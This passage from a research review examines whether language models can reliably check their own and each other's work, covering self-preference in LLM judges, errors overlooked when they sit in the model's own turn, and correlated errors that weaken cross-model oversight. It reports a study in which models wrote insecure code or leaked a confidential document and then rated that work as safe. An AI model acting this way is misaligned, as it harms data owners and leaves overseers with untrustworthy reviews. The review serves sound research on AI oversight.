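The kind of task explains part of the disagreement. Mikhailov and colleagues found the strongest bias on overall quality (5.7 points) and naturalness (5.3), where taste matters, and the weakest on safety (1.7). The safety figure may be low partly because people had rated 95% of the pairs equally safe. Guey and Bougault used instructions that leave little room for taste, which may be why they found no bias. But having a right answer doesn't always prevent self-preference, since Qwen2.5-72B had a 19-point bias on the multiple-choice test.

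What the model's own text is compared with also matters. In Laurito's experiment, the alternative was always a person's text. A judge that strongly prefers model-written text will choose almost any model's description over a person's, so it can't choose its own much more often than other models'. In the other experiments, a judge usually compared its own answer with another model's.

Strong biases in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. The 20 models Yang and colleagues tested ranged from −23 to +31 points but averaged only +1.7, close to Żatuchin's +1.9. So finding no average preference among five models doesn't rule out a strong preference in one of them. Someone choosing a model as a judge should therefore test that particular model.

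Statistical power, the chance that an experiment detects an effect of a given size, explains less of the disagreement between these studies than one might expect. Guey and Bougault could have missed a moderate bias, but Żatuchin calculated that his combined test would detect an average preference of 5 points 97% of the time. If all five of his models had shared a preference as large as the 10 points that Mikhailov and colleagues found for GPT-4o-mini, he would almost certainly have detected it.

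The opposite problem is false confidence. Treating the 21,828 choices in Żatuchin's data as independent would have made the self-preference look highly significant. But the cells of the grid varied about four times as much as that assumes, because judges react differently to particular writers for reasons other than having written the text themselves. Reducing that variation would take more models, rather than more choices from the same five. Similarly, the narrow interval that Ansari and colleagues give, 1.18 to 1.26 places, reflects variation between questions, not how the result would change with eight different models.

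Ansari's experiment is also the only one of these in which every judge favoured itself, and the way it measures bias may be part of the reason. If a judge has its own idea of a good medical answer, it probably writes its answers to match, and its ranking will then differ from those of judges with other ideas. That difference counts as bias even if doctors would agree with the judge.

### Familiar text and independent review

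A judge can prefer familiar text without gaining anything from the verdict or knowing who wrote the text, so changing the payoff shouldn't affect this preference. Hiding the author's name or starting a new session shouldn't help either, because the style is still there. Only a reviewer with different tastes would judge differently. A preference for familiar text therefore produces the same results as a shared blind spot in the four tests described earlier, even though the judge may have all the knowledge it needs.

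Rewriting an answer in a new style removes familiar wording but leaves factual errors in place, so it can separate their effects. *Beyond the Surface*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), measured self-preference before and after rewriting both answers in the same style. Rewriting reduced self-preference by a third to a half, according to Żatuchin's summary. Familiar wording therefore seems to account for a large part of it. The rest may come from features that survive rewriting, such as the choice of points, or from the judge agreeing with what the answer claims.

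Agreement with a text's claims probably explains another result that looks like self-preference. In an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2024), models answered factual questions using two passages, one retrieved by a search and one written by a model. Żatuchin calculated that the models leaned towards their own passages 14.8 points more than towards other models' passages. But a passage that a model writes from memory contains the answer the model would already give. The model may lean towards the passage because it matches that answer, right or wrong, and not because of its style.

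Either way, a related model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, because it probably shares some of the tastes and beliefs of the model that did the work. As with the correlated errors described earlier, choosing a model from another company may help less than one would expect. Mikhailov and colleagues measured agreement between judges on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairs of judges from the same family scored 0.30 on average and other pairs 0.29, although two closely related versions of Llama scored 0.64. The five most accurate judges came from five different companies, yet they agreed with one another more (0.46) than with people (0.28).

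## Do models overlook errors because the text appears as their own earlier words?

A language model may accept a wrong answer just because it appears under the assistant label, which marks the model's own earlier words. To test for this attribution effect, researchers move the same text elsewhere in the conversation. If the model then catches an error it had missed, a lack of knowledge probably wasn't why it missed the error before.

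### The same error from the user and from the model

Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* pairs questions with planted errors, which are wrong answers that the model under test didn't produce. Tsui presented each error in two ways. In one version, the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replied. In the other, the user's message contained only the question, and the wrong answer followed under the assistant label, as if the model had just written it. The model could then continue from that answer.

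In Tsui's example, a model was asked for 1 + 1, and the text already contained the answer 3. The model replied that the answer was 2 when the 3 came from the user, but ended its turn without adding anything when the 3 appeared as its own answer.

The collection has 286 trivial questions like this one. It also has 1,313 school mathematics problems, in which GPT-4.1 had put a mistake into a worked solution, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models had really made. Tsui counted an error as corrected if the model reached the right final answer, and measured the gap between the two versions as

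gap = 1 − (share corrected in the model's turn ÷ share corrected in the user's message)

Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately from the main group, corrected 99.7% of the errors in the trivial questions when they came from the user and 42.7% when they appeared as its own. It therefore left uncorrected about 57% of the errors it was able to correct (1 − 0.427/0.997 = 0.57). This gap averaged 64.5% across the 14 open models in the main experiment, none of which was trained to reason at length before answering.

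Tsui calls this gap the "self-correction blind spot". The term refers to errors that the model knows enough to correct, and does correct when they come from someone else. The name is confusing here because it means almost the opposite of a shared blind spot.

Because the gap is a ratio, it can be large even when moving errors from the model's turn to the user's message leads to few extra corrections. On the harder problems, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18.1% of errors in the user's message and 2.0% of those in its own turn. That is a gap of 89%, but moving the errors to the user's message led the model to correct only about 16 more in every 100, and it still missed most of them.

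Besides the apparent author, the two versions differ in whether the model is expected to reply. It has to respond to a user's message, and a response to a wrong answer will naturally point out the error. When the wrong answer is a finished one in the model's own turn, the model can simply stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the author's role from the position of the text in the conversation. The models also weren't asked to check their answers, so the experiment measures whether they correct themselves unprompted, which is not quite the same as self-review.

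### What makes a model correct itself

Adding the word "Wait" after the wrong answer in the model's own turn reduced the average gap by 89.3%. On the school problems, it raised the share of errors the models corrected in their own turn from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% they corrected when the error came from the user. With "But" or "However", they corrected about 60%.

"Wait" contains no information about arithmetic, so the models must have had the knowledge already. But people usually write "Wait" when they are about to take something back, so the word hints at an error. All the answers in the collection were wrong, so the experiment can't show how often a model would also retract a right answer after "Wait". Huang and colleagues found that a request to check can make models abandon right answers too.

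Tsui's explanation is that models have seen few examples of an assistant correcting itself. Developers train a model to answer questions using examples of good answers, and the people who write or choose these examples prefer polished ones. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in several widely used collections of examples. More than half of the examples contained none, and 95% contained at most one. In two collections written by reasoning models, which go back over their own steps, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

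To test this explanation, Tsui gave Llama 3.1 8B brief extra training on 5,306 examples from one of the two collections. The gap fell by 76.0% on average. Over 98% of the examples came from subjects other than mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematics problems, so it had probably learned a habit of self-correction rather than the facts it needed. On the school problems, the share of errors it corrected in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, but the share of the user's errors it corrected fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also narrowed the gap.

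Models trained to reason at length had a small gap, or did slightly better with errors in their own turn. The most convincing comparison involves Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can run with or without lengthy reasoning on the same weights, and so with the same knowledge. Averaged over the three sets of problems, the 14-billion-parameter version corrected 11.7% of the errors in its own turn without the reasoning and 84.3% with it. Adding "Wait" without the reasoning gave 86.8%.

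In two small models, Tsui also measured the average difference in activations (the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text) between errors in the model's turn and the same errors in the user's message. Subtracting a multiple of that difference while Llama 3.1 8B processed an error in its own turn raised the share it corrected on the school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size had no effect. Where an error appears therefore affects whether the model uses its ability to correct it, but this difference in activations can't be the only mechanism. The model still corrected far fewer errors than when they came from the user, and "Wait" increased corrections while hardly changing the activations in this direction.

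### When someone asks the model to check

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning partway through a problem. They then told the model to audit its reasoning, identify any intermediate result that looked wrong, and correct it before giving the final answer. In the baseline condition, the claim appeared only in the model's reasoning. In the other conditions, it also appeared word for word in a user's message, a calculator's output, or a block of text labelled "memory". A judge model decided whether the model had explicitly said that the claim was wrong.

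The tests covered nine models in 12 combinations of model and problem type. In ten combinations, at least one relabelled version produced a statistically significant improvement, and the largest in each ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B never identified the planted arithmetic error when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but identified it 87% of the time when the claim was repeated as "memory".

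Each combination used only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the result by more than three points. Choosing the best of four labels each time also makes the improvements look somewhat larger than they are. Nine of the 12 combinations still improved significantly after Chen and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. They also selected problems on which the model had carried on without correcting the claim before being asked for an audit, so the results can't show how often models overlook errors in ordinary use.

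Relabelling helped several reasoning models less. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B already identified 77% of the errors in its own reasoning, and the best label added a statistically insignificant 17 points. Qwen3-30B, with its reasoning switched on, gained 30 points from the "memory" label and almost nothing from the others. DeepSeek-R1 identified every error in every condition, though each condition had only 10 to 13 problems.

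Relabelling led models to name the error more often but did not clearly improve their final answers. Without it, Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected the wrong claim in 17% of the arithmetic problems but reached the right final answer in 77%, often by recalculating the figure without mentioning that the earlier one was wrong. With the "memory" label, it rejected the claim in 70% of problems and answered 80% correctly. Llama 3.3 70B's final accuracy fell from 70% to 57%, although with so few problems this could be chance.

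Whether that matters depends on what the review is for. If someone only wants the right answer, the model can silently replace a wrong figure without harm. But a reviewer is usually supposed to point out errors, and if the model corrects one silently, anyone who has already used the old figure gets no warning.

Repetition alone doesn't explain the improvement. To test whether repeating the claim helped just by showing the model where to look, Chen and colleagues repeated it inside the model's own reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B then identified 23% of the errors, not significantly more than before.

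Their other checks suggest that the author's role isn't the whole explanation either. They repeated the claim to the same model in system messages, which normally contain the developer's instructions, and changed only the tag around it. The model identified 70% of the errors when the tag was "memory", 50% when it was "note" and 30% when it was a meaningless string of letters. With plain brackets and no change of role, it identified 33%. So the wording of the tag mattered a good deal even when the role stayed the same. A calculator's output also comes from outside the model, yet it raised Llama's rate on arithmetic only from zero to 3%.

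Where a claim appears can also affect the final answer. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues took arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-72B had already solved and introduced a wrong claim. The model adopted the claim 83% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from a user, a tool or "memory". Adding a single sentence that told the model to treat the memory as true and not to verify it raised the adoption rate for memory claims to 70%.

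Neither Tsui nor Chen and colleagues included correct claims in these comparisons. A model might object more often to what users say, whether or not it is right, so we can't tell whether presenting a claim as the user's made the model better at distinguishing errors from correct claims or only more willing to report an error. Chen and colleagues propose a next experiment that would measure how often relabelling leads a model to reject a correct claim.

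### Rating work in the conversation that produced it

An experiment with both good and bad work can separate the two. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code, mostly their own, and actions such as forwarding a confidential email. The model rated the work either in the same turn it produced it or in its next turn. For comparison, it rated the same work in a fresh context, presented in a user's message.

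Models generally rated their work as safer and more correct in the conversation where they had produced it than in a fresh one. In one task, the researchers hid comments in a codebase that tempted the model to write insecure code, and kept the cases in which it did. In one comparison, the model was five times as likely to approve this code when it appeared as its own earlier work as when it appeared in a fresh context. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when it had just leaked the document. Large changes in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

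Telling a model outright who had written the code made little difference to its ratings. In a fresh context, Khullar and colleagues described insecure code as the model's own, as another model's, or without naming an author. Each model's average ratings under the three descriptions were typically within half a point of one another on the ten-point scale. Ratings fell much more when the code appeared in the conversation as something the model had just produced.

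The researchers could run tests on some of the code to see which pieces worked. They then measured how well the ratings separated correct code from incorrect code, using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct piece gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC is also the score a reviewer would be expected to get in the forced-choice test described earlier.

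Suppose a model rates two working pieces of code at 7 and 9 and two faulty pieces at 3 and 6. Both working pieces are rated above both faulty ones, so the AUROC is 1. If the model adds a point to every rating, the order stays the same and so does the AUROC. Changing only the reporting threshold also leaves the AUROC the same, because it doesn't affect the order. But if only the faulty pieces gain two points, their ratings become 5 and 8. The faulty piece at 8 is now rated above the working piece at 7, so one of the four comparisons between working and faulty code is wrong and the AUROC falls to 0.75.

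In the experiment, the AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated its code in a fresh context, 0.89 in the same turn and 0.92 in the next turn. If the ratings follow the two bell curves described earlier, sensitivity fell from about 3.3 in a fresh context to about 1.7 in the same turn and 2.0 in the next. Ratings of faulty code rose more than ratings of working code, so a general rise in ratings doesn't fully explain the drop. But ratings are capped at 10, so working code may have had less room to rise, which could account for some of the difference.

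The paper is also inconsistent about which model supplied the comparison ratings. The text reports a result of 0.99 for models rating their own code in a fresh context, and elsewhere names Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer. But according to the caption of the ratings graph, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code for comparison. If the caption is right, part of the fall may come from using two different reviewers.

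If the 0.99 score came from GPT-5 rating its own code in a fresh context, GPT-5 could recognise nearly all of its own failures, and a shared blind spot could explain very little. If Claude supplied the ratings, we know only that a different model could recognise GPT-5's failures.

Other parts of the experiment don't depend on this comparison. Khullar and colleagues had each model rate its own code and every other model's, and measured how much the rating changed when the code appeared as the reviewer's own earlier work. The change was usually largest when the reviewer had actually written the code. The self-preference described in the previous section can't explain this by itself, because a preference for familiar text would also raise the rating in a fresh context.

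In this respect the result differs from those of the other two experiments, which found large effects with text the model had not written. The tasks may explain the difference. Tsui and Chen measured whether a model would volunteer or name a correction, while Khullar and colleagues asked for a number, which a model can give without contradicting anything it has said. Khullar and colleagues also found that allowing Claude Sonnet 4 more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias, although reasoning models had done well in the other experiments.

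### Motive, commitment or formatting

A model that favours its own work might be showing motivated bias. The best test would be to change what the model stands to gain from its verdict, which none of the three experiments did. But if motivated bias were the cause, telling a model that it had written the code should have made its ratings more favourable, and in Khullar's experiment this had little effect. Adding the word "Wait" also restored most corrections, although it didn't change the consequences of making them.

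Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing something commits a model to it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested this more directly. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told it what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was, and asked for a final choice. They showed Gemma its first answer in half the trials and replaced it with "xx" in the rest.

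Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the other model disagreed with Gemma, these rates rose to 39.2% and 85.0%. When the other model's answer was replaced by "xx", so that Gemma had no reason to reconsider, it never changed a visible answer. Seeing its answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although the answer gave Gemma no new information about the city.

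Gemma did more than copy the answer it was shown. Kumaran and colleagues also asked it which of two numbers was even, and sometimes displayed the wrong number as its earlier answer. Gemma changed this wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its real answer only 8.8% of the time. It may have corrected so many planted errors because, unlike the models in Tsui's experiment, it had to answer again.

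Gemma gave too much weight to advice against its answer, whereas a model with an interest in having been right should also give such advice too little. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice reduced its confidence about 2.6 times as much as the adviser's stated accuracy justified. When the answer was visible, the reduction was still 2.0 times the justified amount, after allowing for the boost from seeing the answer. This fits two separate tendencies, to stay consistent with earlier words and to give way to criticism, better than it fits an attempt to defend a result.

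The effect could instead come from formatting, if models have learned to treat text differently depending on the labels around it. The differences between "memory", "note" and a meaningless tag support this, as does the fact that Tsui reduced the gap with a few thousand training examples. But the label alone would not explain why Khullar and colleagues found a larger effect when the model had actually written the code.

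Commitment and formatting may be less distinct in a language model than they sound. In most of a model's training examples, an assistant's next sentence agrees with the last one. A model that has learned this pattern will behave as though committed to its earlier words, even with no motive to defend them. Trouche's participants similarly judged their own arguments more critically when they thought the arguments were someone else's, though people may have different reasons.

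This seems the most likely explanation of the findings so far, but it hasn't been fully tested, partly because Khullar's fresh context removed the whole conversation and not just the assistant label. A stronger test would vary the label and the consequences of the verdict separately, and include both correct and incorrect work by the model.

### Planted errors and own errors

Tsui and Chen measured these gaps on errors that the experimenters had inserted. Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves. He showed each of three small models (Qwen2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) its own wrong answers in user messages. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the type of question.

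The difference can be large. When errors came from the user, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 80% of the planted errors in the trivial questions, 65% of those in the school problems, and 18% of the errors in the harder problems, which were real mistakes by other language models. Of its own errors in mathematics, it corrected 9.9% in one collection and 4.3% in another. Some of the decline is due to differences in how hard the problems were. But even when Tsui left out the hardest olympiad-style problems from the first collection, the model corrected only 12.4% of its own errors.

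Planted errors overstate how much a model's error correction would improve if its own answers were presented as a user's. An experimenter can plant errors in answers to questions the model can answer, but the model's own errors are concentrated in questions it can't. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. Of its ten errors, nine come from gaps in its knowledge and one is a slip. An experimenter then plants an error in each of the 100 answers. If the model corrects only 30 of them in its own turn, but all 91 that it has the knowledge to correct when they come from a user, the change of presentation recovers 61 errors. With the model's real errors, the same change can recover only the slip, one error out of ten.

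Tsui describes the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of their own errors that the models knew enough to catch. A model that failed to correct an error in the user's message may have had the knowledge and not used it. But some of the successes may have been luck, since a model that tries a question again will sometimes get it right no matter who seems to have given the first answer. Asking the models the same questions again, without displaying any answer, would show how many were lucky.

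These figures come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may have the knowledge to catch more of their own errors. In Khullar's experiment, the models had also written the faulty code themselves. If GPT-5 really could separate its working code from its faulty code almost perfectly in a fresh context, changing the presentation would help far more than Tsui's figures suggest, at least on that task. But a low rating doesn't identify the fault, and a model that rates its code as faulty may still be unable to fix it.

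## Do models miss their own errors because they lack the knowledge to see them?

If a model still misses its errors in a fresh context that doesn't show who wrote the answer, the assistant label can't be the reason. A shared blind spot is the obvious explanation, although a model that approves nearly everything would miss them too. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested self-review under these conditions in VeriMap, an audit they describe in *Verification Mirage*.

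The study used six small vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each model answered questions about medical images, such as whether a scan shows a particular finding or which side of the body it is on. The images came from five datasets. In a new session, the same model received the image, the question and its earlier answer, and judged whether the answer was correct.

On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, so they caught 29% of their errors. The detailed results imply that they wrongly flagged about 16% of their correct answers, which gives a sensitivity of only about 0.4. These rates are almost the same as those of the hypothetical reviewer with a gap in her knowledge, who caught 31% of errors and wrongly flagged 16% of correct work. But a reviewer who doesn't look carefully can have the same rates, so they don't show whether the models lacked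 the knowledge to see their errors.

The 71% figure probably overstates the problem for other kinds of work. In a smaller comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones.

### Own errors and other models' errors

Jin and colleagues then had each of the six models judge the wrong answers of all six, without telling it which model had written them. This gave 122,364 judgments of 20,394 wrong answers. Their analysis accounted for how lenient each model was as a reviewer and how convincing its mistakes were. All six models still accepted their own errors more readily than those of other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53.

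The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a model accepts 70% of other models' wrong answers, the odds of acceptance are 70 to 30, or 2.33. An odds ratio of 2.32 for its own wrong answers multiplies those odds by 2.32, giving 5.4, or an acceptance rate of 84%. An odds ratio of 8.53 gives odds of 19.9, or an acceptance rate of 95%. The ratios apply to a given question, so overall acceptance rates usually differ by less.

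A gap in knowledge could produce this result without favouritism. Suppose a model accepts 80% of wrong answers to questions it can't answer and 20% of wrong answers to questions it can. Nearly all of its own wrong answers are to questions it can't answer, so it accepts about 80% of them. If it can answer half of the questions that another model got wrong, it accepts 50% of that model's errors. The odds of acceptance are 4 for its own errors and 1 for the other model's, so the odds ratio is 4.

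But the same selection makes the result hard to interpret. A model's wrong answer is usually the one it found most plausible, so it will probably find that answer plausible again. The cause could be a missing fact, a careless reading of the image, or a preference for certain wording, which hiding the author's name doesn't remove. The analysis partly allowed for how readily each model accepts wrong answers to a particular question. A cleaner test would use only questions that the reviewer also got wrong, as Roytburg and colleagues did in their experiments on self-preference.

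Jin and colleagues had all six models judge 1,200 answers, half of them right, to test whether the models simply favoured their own answers, right or wrong. On average, the models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers. Their preference for their own answers was 7.09 points stronger when the answers were wrong (95% interval 2.21 to 11.97). Much of this difference came from Gemma-4-E4B, whose preference was 26 points stronger for wrong answers. The average for the other five models was 3.3 points. When Jin and colleagues compared the odds for each model separately and corrected for testing six models, no model showed a significant difference.

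Models could prefer their own *right* answers without favouritism. Suppose a reviewer checks each answer by solving the problem again and comparing the results. It will accept its own answers, right or wrong, and reject another model's right answer whenever it would have got the question wrong itself. It will therefore seem to prefer its own work, both right and wrong, even though it doesn't know who wrote each answer and checks them all in the same way. The follow-up therefore can't distinguish favouritism from ignorance, and Jin and colleagues don't claim to have identified the mechanism. They suggest that shared blind spots, answer style and other features of each model may all contribute.

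### What happens when the model solves the problem again

A proposed answer might mislead a reviewer who would otherwise have answered correctly. Jin and colleagues tested this by showing the models the image and question again without the wrong answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it.

By a stricter count, the models corrected only 8.3% of 1,503 wrong answers. Even on questions with only two possible answers, where any change would have fixed the error, they corrected only 13.9%. The overall rate is within the range for Tsui's small models, which corrected 4.3% to 10.8% of their own errors when a user presented those errors to them.

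So most of these errors didn't depend on seeing the proposed answer. But the repetition doesn't show why a model made an error. It may lack the medical knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and misread the image the same way each time. In a separate test, the models judged and revised their answers for five rounds, and their average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

### Missing knowledge or readiness to approve

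Some of Jin's other tests suggest that missing knowledge isn't the whole explanation. In one, the researchers took 255 cases in which a model called Phi-4 had accepted an answer, and asked it about a different answer to the same question. It accepted the second answer too in 187 cases (73%). In 68 of the 255 cases, one answer was "yes" and the other "no", and Phi-4 accepted both in 63 of them. Phi-4 was leaning towards approval regardless of its knowledge, since a reviewer who doesn't know the answer might guess wrongly but would not normally approve both a statement and its opposite.

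In another test, researchers gave models the missing knowledge. Five models judged whether a marked structure was to the left or right of an image's midpoint, or above or below it. Without help, they were right in 48% of 400 attempts, about what you would expect from guessing. Accuracy rose to 57% when the researchers gave them the coordinate that decided the question, but was 44% when they gave them the other coordinate, which was equally true but irrelevant.

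The improvement shows that the relevant fact helped and that extra information in general did not. But even when the models were given the coordinate that settled the answer, about 40% of their clear verdicts were wrong. A person who knew that the structure was 30% of the way across the image would hardly ever put it on the right. These models often failed to use knowledge they had been given, so a lack of knowledge can't be the only reason they miss errors.

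A larger model had much better sensitivity but a higher threshold for reporting errors. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested Google's Gemma 3 27B, which answered 7,227 trivia questions and then judged its own answers. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. It caught about as small a share of its errors as the medical models did, but it almost never flagged a right answer. Its sensitivity was 1.67, against about 0.4 for the medical models.

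Some caution about flagging answers was justified, since Gemma had answered about three questions correctly for every one it got wrong. If missing an error and wrongly flagging a right answer were equally bad, the best threshold would be about 1.5 on the scale used earlier, but Gemma's was about 2.2. If the evidence follows the two bell curves, the lower threshold would have caught about 56% of its errors instead of 32%, and wrongly flagged about 7% of its right answers instead of 2%. Gemma therefore had some evidence for many of the errors it missed. Catching the remaining 44% would have required better evidence, and Gemma probably lacked the knowledge to recognize some of them.

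Gemma was better at judging planted wrong answers than its own answers. Its sensitivity ranged from 2.57 for plausible planted answers to 5.08 for unrelated ones. This matches the difference between planted errors and models' own errors in Tsui's experiments.

Knowing that an answer is wrong also takes less knowledge than replacing it. Someone who remembers only that Sydney isn't the capital of Australia can reject that answer without knowing that the capital is Canberra. After judging its answers, Gemma answered the questions again, and its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Both times it generated its answers by choosing the most likely words, so the improvement didn't come from random sampling. But when it changed an answer, the new one was right only about 28% to 40% of the time.

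### How much a review adds

The share of errors a reviewer catches doesn't show how much the review improves the work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use a measure they call verifier gain. One model, the solver, keeps producing answers to a problem until another model, the verifier, accepts one. Verifier gain compares the accepted answers with the solver's answers in general:

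verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 answers right, and the verifier accepts 95% of the right answers and 71% of the wrong ones. It accepts 57 right answers and 28.4 wrong ones, so its precision is 57/85.4, or 66.7%, a gain of 6.7 percentage points over the solver's 60% accuracy. If the verifier accepted only 30% of the wrong answers, it would accept 12 of them, and its precision would be 82.6%, a gain of 22.6 points.

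The formula assumes the solver can keep trying indefinitely. When Lu and colleagues let models make up to ten attempts, the formula predicted the improvements well, and better than it did with three attempts.

Researchers tested 37 models from seven families on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, Sudoku and scientific knowledge. Review helped least when models checked their own answers, somewhat more when another model from the same family checked them, and most when a model from a different family did. Models that were better at solving problems accepted *more* wrong answers when reviewing their own work or their family's, but slightly fewer when reviewing work from other families.

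A shared blind spot would explain this, but so would a limit built into the measure. A solver that is already right 90% of the time can't gain more than 10 points. With the better of the two verifiers above, it would gain only 6.6, compared with 22.6 for the solver that is right 60% of the time. When a strong model reviews its own work, the solver is also strong, whereas the average for other families includes weaker solvers with more errors to remove. The averages may therefore overstate the cross-family advantage. This limit doesn't directly affect the rate of false acceptance, although a strong model's few remaining errors are probably harder for any reviewer to see.

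Lu and colleagues also compared pairs of models by how similar their solutions were, using a program that scores texts as similar when their meanings are. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted, even when the models came from different families. For those cross-family pairs, the gain from verification also fell as similarity rose. But similar solutions can reflect similar style as well as similar gaps in knowledge, and two strong models may resemble each other mainly because both are often right.

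The differences between tasks are better evidence that knowledge matters. Review helped more with mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than with questions about science or general knowledge. Solving a Sudoku may take a long time, but it's easy to check that no row, column or box repeats a digit. There is no similar shortcut for checking which enzyme digests a certain sugar. The reviewer has to recall the fact, and the model had the same chance to recall it when it produced the answer. Many of Jin's medical questions are like the enzyme question, since checking where a lesion is requires finding it again.

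### Models that have already checked

Lu and colleagues suggest another reason strong models gain so little from self-review, which is that they have already checked their work while solving the problem. The researchers searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

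This fits the idea of a shared blind spot. If a model corrects the errors it can see while solving the problem, the errors that remain are mostly ones it can't see. A second review by the same model will then find little, as in the earlier example, where 40 of the 100 errors were invisible and further reviews found little. A low gain from the second review doesn't mean that self-review is useless, because the model may have done the useful reviewing while solving the problem, before anyone measured it.

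Those checks may not correct much. According to *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), steps in which a model checks or reconsiders its work often make up a third or more of its reasoning. The share was highest on the easier of the problem sets, so models don't seem to reserve checking for the problems where they need it most. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that once a reasoning model reaches a possible answer, its later reflections mostly confirm that answer and seldom change it.

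If those reflections find few errors, they can't have removed all the visible ones. But a model can also correct a step before it reaches any answer, and *First Try Matters* counts only reflections that come after the first answer. Tsui's comparison of Qwen3 with and without its lengthy reasoning suggests that the reasoning as a whole corrects many errors, at least when someone has planted them. The word counts can't show which checks corrected errors, since "wait" may or may not introduce a real correction.

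### How far the gaps extend to other models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* suggests that a reviewer from another family may have the same gaps. Among 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so they would have agreed a third of the time by chance. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, pairs of models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

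When one of these models marks another's answers, it gives credit for wrong answers that it would also have given, so it overrates models less accurate than itself. It also underrates more accurate models, because it marks them down for right answers to questions it would have gotten wrong.

Two models can easily agree more often than equal chance would predict, however, because some wrong options are much more tempting than others. If models that don't know the answer choose the three wrong options 75%, 15% and 10% of the time, two such models will agree 59.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10²), even though they choose independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses other models' answers to estimate how strongly each question draws models to the same mistake. This adjustment helps show whether two particular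 models are unusually alike, but a mistake that tempts every model is still a shared blind spot, and it still matters when choosing a reviewer.

Some shared wrong answers have causes other than beliefs about the subject. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) reasoned that models should tend to miss questions together when those questions require the same missing knowledge, and looked for such groups of questions across 24 models. Apart from differences in general ability, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When he rotated the options, the preference stayed with the letter. Most of it came from one very small model, and only a slight pattern remained after he allowed for guessing.

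This is evidence against large, coherent gaps, such as a model knowing nothing about a whole branch of law. It is weaker evidence against separate gaps that each affect a single question. Ali also found no groups when one model answered the questions repeatedly and independently, but that test can't detect a fixed gap, because a question the model always gets wrong has no variation to compare with other questions.

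Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two good models will agree often simply because both are right. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions, they would agree by chance about 65% of the time: 0.8 × 0.8 for right answers plus 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ for wrong ones. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their similarity is about 0.28. The full version of the measure uses the probability each model gives to every option. This calculation assumes that models are equally likely to choose any of the wrong options, so similarity can also be high because the questions have one wrong option that is especially attractive.

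Goel and colleagues found that among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models. Each judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, compared with 67% of answers from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). Goel and colleagues note that they haven't shown that similarity causes the higher marks, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also making it worse.

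### Whether newer models still share errors

The models in those two comparisons are now old. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. Each model chose the better of two responses in 400 pairs and agreed with the reference verdict 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means they err independently and 1 means they always err together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

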